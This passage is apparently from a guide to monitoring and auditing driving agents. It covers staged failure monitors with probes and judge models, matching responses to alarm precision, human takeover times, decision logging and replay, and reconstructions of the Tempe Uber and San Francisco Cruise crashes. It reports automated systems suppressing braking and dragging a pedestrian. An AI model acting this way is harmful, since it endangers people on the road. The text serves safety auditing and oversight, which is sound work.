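2. **Only in flagged cycles:** a slower check, such as a small judge model that takes 160 milliseconds.
3. **For the record only:** a large model that takes several seconds, which is too late for the brakes.

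The distance rule must be able to apply the brakes without waiting for the second stage. The probe's alarms can wait for confirmation.

Suppose the probe flags 95% of faulty cycles and 2% of sound ones, and the second stage confirms 90% of the faulty cycles it receives and 5% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, the two stages together catch 85.5% of faulty cycles and raise a false alarm in 0.1% of sound ones. But the errors may coincide, for example if rain causes errors in both stages. In a minute of sound driving, the slow second stage runs about 12 times instead of 600. It can remove false alarms but can't recover a fault that the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be low.

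Bursts of flags can delay the slow second-stage check. If the probe flags ten cycles in a row and the second stage checks their frames in order, it finishes the tenth 700 milliseconds after that frame arrived. If it always skips to the newest frame, it finishes each check within 260 milliseconds of the frame's arrival.

The car can also gain time by braking gently while the check runs. One second of braking at 2 m/s² reduces the speed from 15 to 13 m/s. The car travels 1 metre less in that second than it would at constant speed, and then needs 4.7 metres less to stop. This gains nearly four control cycles. If the second stage still hasn't returned a result by the latest switching point, the fallback has to take over.

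### Matching the response to the alarm

How strongly the car should react depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. If p is the alarm's precision, the expected benefit of a response is

p × (harm it prevents) − (1 − p) × (cost of a needless response).

The table sets the harm of a collision at 100. The other values are only examples, and a developer would have to estimate them for each kind of road.

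| Response | Harm prevented | Cost if needless | Best when precision is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 0 | 0 | Below 3% |
| Slow down | 30 | 1 | 3% to 12% |
| Replan with more room | 60 | 5 | 12% to 40% |
| Stop | 90 | 25 | Above 40% |

With these values, an alarm with 14% precision justifies replanning but not stopping. The precision used here has to be the one expected when the agent is in service.

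The response also depends on the time available, since a car with 1.1 seconds to brake can't wait for anyone's approval. Hildebrandt proposes that a system for air traffic controllers choose its response by severity, time pressure, how reversible the consequences are and its own confidence. In his example, two aircraft will come into conflict in four to five minutes, so the system makes an urgent recommendation. For critical cases, it prepares an action that the controller can accept in a single step. It never acts alone, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

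A needless stop has a penalty of 25 in the table because stopping can itself cause a crash. Suppose another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car also brakes at 6 m/s², the car behind hits it while travelling about 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster. If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 8 metres.

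Stopping is dangerous in other places, such as a motorway lane or a railway crossing. There the car has to pull over or drive on slowly, so it must know where the lane ends and whether the shoulder is free. If the alarm was about perception, the car may not have this information. An auditor should check that each fallback still works without whatever has just failed. Most aircraft can't stop at all, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft fly in a safe circle and a spacecraft move to a safe orbit.

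### A person as the fallback

Many designs hand control to a human driver when the system fails. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 40.5 metres in that time, so the average driver would take over just after hitting the obstacle. Some drivers take much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton gave 26 drivers in a simulator as much time as they wanted, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

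Drivers who have taken the wheel may still not know what is around them. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Their placement stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. People can therefore serve as a fallback for events that can be predicted well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, but the fallback for an obstacle 40 metres away has to be automatic.

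When there is time for a person to help, the car has to choose what to show. Kridalukmana (2021), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming with a Supportive Situation Awareness Model*, lists 11 kinds of information and selects among them by how long the situation will last. In a traffic-light example with a minute or two available, the driver learns five things:

- what the car will do next
- the state of the objects that matter, such as the light and the car ahead
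- what task the car is performing
- how likely it is to fail
- the reason for its decision

If the situation lasts less than 15 seconds, the car leaves out the reason and shows the other four. It shows details of its internal processing only when there are more than five minutes available.

Dropping the reason first is sensible, but a 15-second limit is too coarse for emergencies because it treats 1 second and 14 seconds alike. Some of the messages are also long. One warning about an unrecognised traffic light has 25 words and takes about six seconds to read at four words a second. The car travels 94 metres in that time, and in this example it is designed to keep going when it can't recognise the light. Kridalukmana demonstrates the scheme with a rule-based agent in two simulated situations, which doesn't show how much real drivers would take in.

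Hildebrandt, following Endsley, distinguishes transparency, which makes the system's state available in real time, from explainability, which helps people understand its behaviour afterwards. A driver about to take over needs transparency. The message "No vehicle detected ahead" describes the car's present state, and a driver who can see a stopped lorry knows at once what is wrong. Engineers have days to work out why the network missed the lorry.

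A display of the present state can also mislead. Kridalukmana points out that an object on the car's screen doesn't necessarily affect what the car does. An auditor should therefore check where the display gets its objects. If they come from separate camera software, a driver may see a cyclist on the screen and assume the car will brake for him, even though the policy doesn't represent him.

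## Reconstructing a decision after the event

After a crash or a near miss, investigators can only work with what the agent recorded. They want to know what the agent took its situation to be and whether that explains what it did. With good enough records, they can rerun the decision with something changed and see whether their explanation holds.

### What to record

| Record | What investigators need it for |
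|---|---|
| Camera frames and other sensor readings | Running the decision again |
| Exact version of the network and its software | Running the same calculation |
| Random seeds and the network's memory, if it has one | Getting the same result |
| Activations, or a compressed form of them | Applying probes, and checking the replay |
| Commands, alarms and any handover to a fallback | Comparing the replay with what happened |
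| Arrival time of each input and sending time of each command | Finding out which frame each decision used |

The activations can be stored in little space. The failure monitor VLA-TuG averages a layer's activations into 6,144 numbers. At 2 bytes each and ten decisions a second, that is about 123 kilobytes a second, or 442 megabytes an hour. A single uncompressed camera at 1920 × 1080 pixels produces about 500 times as much.

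Averaging loses detail, though. If the layer holds separate activations for 600 tokens, storing them all takes about 25 megabytes a second. A car can keep the full activations for the last minute or so, continuously overwriting the oldest, and save them permanently after an alarm, hard braking or a collision. It should also save some random stretches, because an agent that fails to notice a danger may not raise an alarm.

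The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, and the companies that supply or use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. The Act doesn't require the logs to include activations or to allow an exact replay. Its logging rules also don't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which come under their own EU safety laws.

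### When a replay is exact

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so the same weights, inputs, memory and random seed should give the same command. In practice the hardware and software have to match too, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a common 16-bit format can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and how many inputs they process together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a close decision.

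Other gaps in the record matter more. If the car stores compressed video, the network receives slightly different pixels in the replay than it did on the road. If a frame arrived late and the network used the previous one, the replay has to do the same. If a company runs a language model as a service and doesn't store the seed, nobody can repeat a particular run. Investigators can instead restart the model many times from the same point, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity incidents, and report how often it does the same thing.

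The first step is always to replay the decision without changing anything and compare the result with the stored command and activations. If they don't match, any later experiment on the replay tests a somewhat different agent from the one that made the decision.

Even an exact replay of the agent's decisions can't show how the street would have looked if the agent had acted differently. If investigators change an input and the car now brakes at 6 m/s², it would be 3 metres further back than in the recording after one second and 12 metres after two, so the remaining frames no longer show what its camera would have seen. From then on, investigators need a simulator and assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

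### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system and employed an operator to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

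| Seconds before impact | What the system took her to be | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
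| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and without them it couldn't tell that she was walking across the road. Between changes, it assumed she was moving as objects of that class usually do, so it expected a vehicle or a bicycle to follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

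The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator at the start of that second. By the end, it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking only to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

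A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the mistake in the situation model did more harm than the second in which the system suppressed braking, though both made the crash worse. When that second began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking could build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. (These figures ignore any delay in the brakes.) To stop within the original limits, the car would have had to start braking about 42 metres away, a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment the system classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

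Investigators could read the system's records because it labeled what it detected with names such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". The case for readable designs rests largely on records like these. But nobody was reading them during those 5.6 seconds, and when an object's label changed, the system's rules discarded its past movement, which was needed to predict its path. An auditor could have found the fault beforehand by simulating someone crossing a road, switching the label halfway and checking whether the predicted path stayed the same.

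The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

The NTSB also depended on Uber for much of its evidence. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the company supplied a data summary and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators checked Uber's data on the car's motion against Volvo's recording modules, and the two matched. They had no second source for the classifications.

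### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco moments after another car had struck her. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from Exponent's analysis and a law firm's report.

| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the taxi's system did |
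|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The other car was heading for the pedestrian | Predicted paths consistent with a collision between them, but did not consider one |
| −2.9 | The other car hit her | Kept its speed |
| −2.0 | She was still in contact with the other car | Lost track of her, apart from brief intervals |
| −0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | She was directly ahead | Braked and steered for "occupied space" |
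| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | Classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The taxi stopped with her underneath | Began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 metres | Had slowed because a wheel was slipping |

According to the recall notice filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the system based its response to a collision on the place of impact, the road users involved and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over was a normal response to a collision from the side, so the taxi's action fitted its model of the situation, but that model was wrong. The wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

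A second error, according to Cruise, was a fault in the map that kept the taxi from recognising it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise calls this a contributing factor and the taxi's mistaken detection of a side impact the main one. Engineers could test that ranking by replaying the moment after the stop with only the impact detection corrected, then with only the map corrected. If each correction alone keeps the taxi still, both errors were necessary for it to move.

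Koopman also objects to the decision rule. He argues that the taxi should at least have waited for its remote staff before moving, because the system had recent evidence that someone had been hit nearby and had then disappeared from its tracking.

Cruise also states in its summary that the taxi "unavoidably" struck the woman. But Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the taxi would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. An auditor therefore needs the timeline and can't rely on the company's summary alone.

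This crash also shows that a record has to start well before an impact and continue after it. The taxi had been tracking the pedestrian for 38 seconds before it hit her, and it dragged her after the impact. Volvo's built-in modules in the Tempe car stored only 8 to 15 seconds. Investigators also need to know what the people involved could see. The taxi first sent its remote staff a three-second clip showing only the collision, then connected them to live video while it was pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what those staff saw. A log should therefore include the images the system showed to each person and the time it showed them.

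### What would have happened otherwise

Both Uber and Volvo tried to work out how a different system would have handled the Tempe crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The test was useful, though Uber ran it itself. Because Uber had changed several things since the crash, the result doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from keeping her earlier positions. To find that out, Uber would have had to rerun the data through the old software with only that rule changed.

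Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying her path is better than assuming a single one, because nobody knows exactly how she would have moved. However, Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the 20 variations weren't a random sample, so 17 out of 20 is not the probability that the car would have avoided her.

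Companies also compare their cars with imaginary human drivers. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison depends on what the model assumes about the human driver. If the imaginary driver also approaches at 17 mph, the model compares only reactions, and a driver who slowed down near the school might have done better than both. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone.

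### Debrief, an agent that replays its own decisions

A more systematic way of changing one thing at a time dates from 1994, when Johnson, in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described a program called Debrief. It explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a rule-based agent that flew a simulated fighter aircraft. After a mission, a user could pick a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask why. Debrief then worked as follows:

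1. **Recall the situation.** During the mission, Debrief stored which properties of the situation had changed at each important decision. From these it could rebuild the whole situation later.
2. **Check the recall.** It disconnected the agent from the simulator, gave it the rebuilt situation and checked that it made the same decision. Sometimes it did not, because the decision had already altered the situation before Debrief stored it. Debrief then looked for a version between that situation and the preceding one.
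3. **Remove one property at a time.** If the agent now decided differently, the property mattered. If the property was an object, such as the other aircraft, Debrief went on to remove that object's own properties one by one.
4. **Report the result.** It listed the properties that mattered and an action the agent might have taken instead.

Debrief analysed the decision to use weapons with seven simulations. It used two to find out that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out what about the aircraft mattered. The agent had fired partly because it knew that the aircraft was hostile and that the rules allowed an attack. Users could then ask why the agent believed the rules allowed it, and Debrief analysed that belief in the same way.

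US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried the system found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour. They asked many questions about the agent's beliefs, so Johnson added a feature to answer them. He doesn't report how often the explanations were correct, but the method partly checks them because each reason comes from a decision that changed.

Debrief could miss a reason if the agent had acted because something was absent, unless the agent had explicitly recorded that thing as "unknown". Removing one property at a time can also miss reasons when each was enough on its own. Suppose a car brakes if the vehicle ahead is close or shows brake lights. If both are true, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Investigators would have to remove both together, and with 20 properties there are 190 pairs to try.

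The first two steps apply to neural networks almost unchanged. The third is harder because a network's activations aren't a list of named properties that someone can delete. Investigators can instead edit the scene or, with appropriate controls, push the activations along a probe's direction. Because a network's output often changes gradually, investigators must also decide beforehand how much less braking counts as a different decision.

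### A structured review for people

Replays test explanations, but people still have to come up with them. The US Army has used a method called the After-Action Review since the 1970s to keep such discussions orderly. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for one person who is judging an AI agent. After learning the rules and the agent's objectives, the reviewer repeats these questions every few decisions:

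- What should happen next?
- What actually happened?
- Why did it happen?
- What would you change?

Reviewers answer the first question before they watch, so they can't adjust their expectations to the result. They also give their own reasons before they see the agent's explanation.

Dodge and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent used neural networks to predict how the game would continue after each possible action. In the first study, 11 students, one at a time, reviewed a game. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one found them unhelpful.

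In the second study, 22 students saw one of two explanations of the same agent. One group saw only the actions the agent had considered and the value it gave each, while the other also saw the future situations it had predicted. The second group made 48 remarks that drew on the explanation and reported nine problems with the agent, compared with 20 remarks and four problems in the first group. In all four of its reports, the first group disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example asking why it hadn't spent all its money. The second group could point to predictions that had turned out wrong. The second group also found the task less demanding but more frustrating, although only 15 people across the study answered those questions.

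Neither study included people who reviewed the agent without the method, so the results can't establish how much it helped. The number of remarks people made also doesn't show whether they judged the agent correctly. But at least for finding faults, a prediction that reviewers can compare with the record seems more useful than a score. Probes could supply such predictions for a driving network, for example of where a cyclist would be two seconds later.

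The structure didn't stop people from inventing reasons. In the first study, several participants seemed sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular enemy base. The explanation could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two steps ahead.

### One recording and a plausible story

A single recording nearly always fits several explanations, and it is easy to accept the first plausible one. In Tempe, the driving system's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. Someone who saw only the video, in which she becomes visible about two seconds before impact, might conclude that the darkness hid her until it was too late.

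Suppose a car with a learned driving network hits a stopped van. The recording shows a low sun behind the van, and an engineer concludes that glare hid it from the camera. A probe even fails to find the van in the activations, which fits the story. But the van's brake lights were also off. To separate the two explanations, the engineer rebuilds the scene in a simulator and runs 50 approaches in each of four versions, with slightly different starting speeds and distances. The results might look like this:

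| Scene | Approaches in which the car stops in time (of 50) |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 3 |
| Sun removed | 5 |
| Brake lights on | 47 |
| Sun removed and brake lights on | 49 |

The first row confirms that the simulator reproduces the failure. If it had given 40, the rebuilt scene would have lacked whatever caused the crash, and the other rows would have been worthless. Removing the sun barely helps, though it should have let the car stop nearly every time if glare were the cause. The brake lights make almost all the difference, so a sunshade over the camera would not have prevented the next crash.
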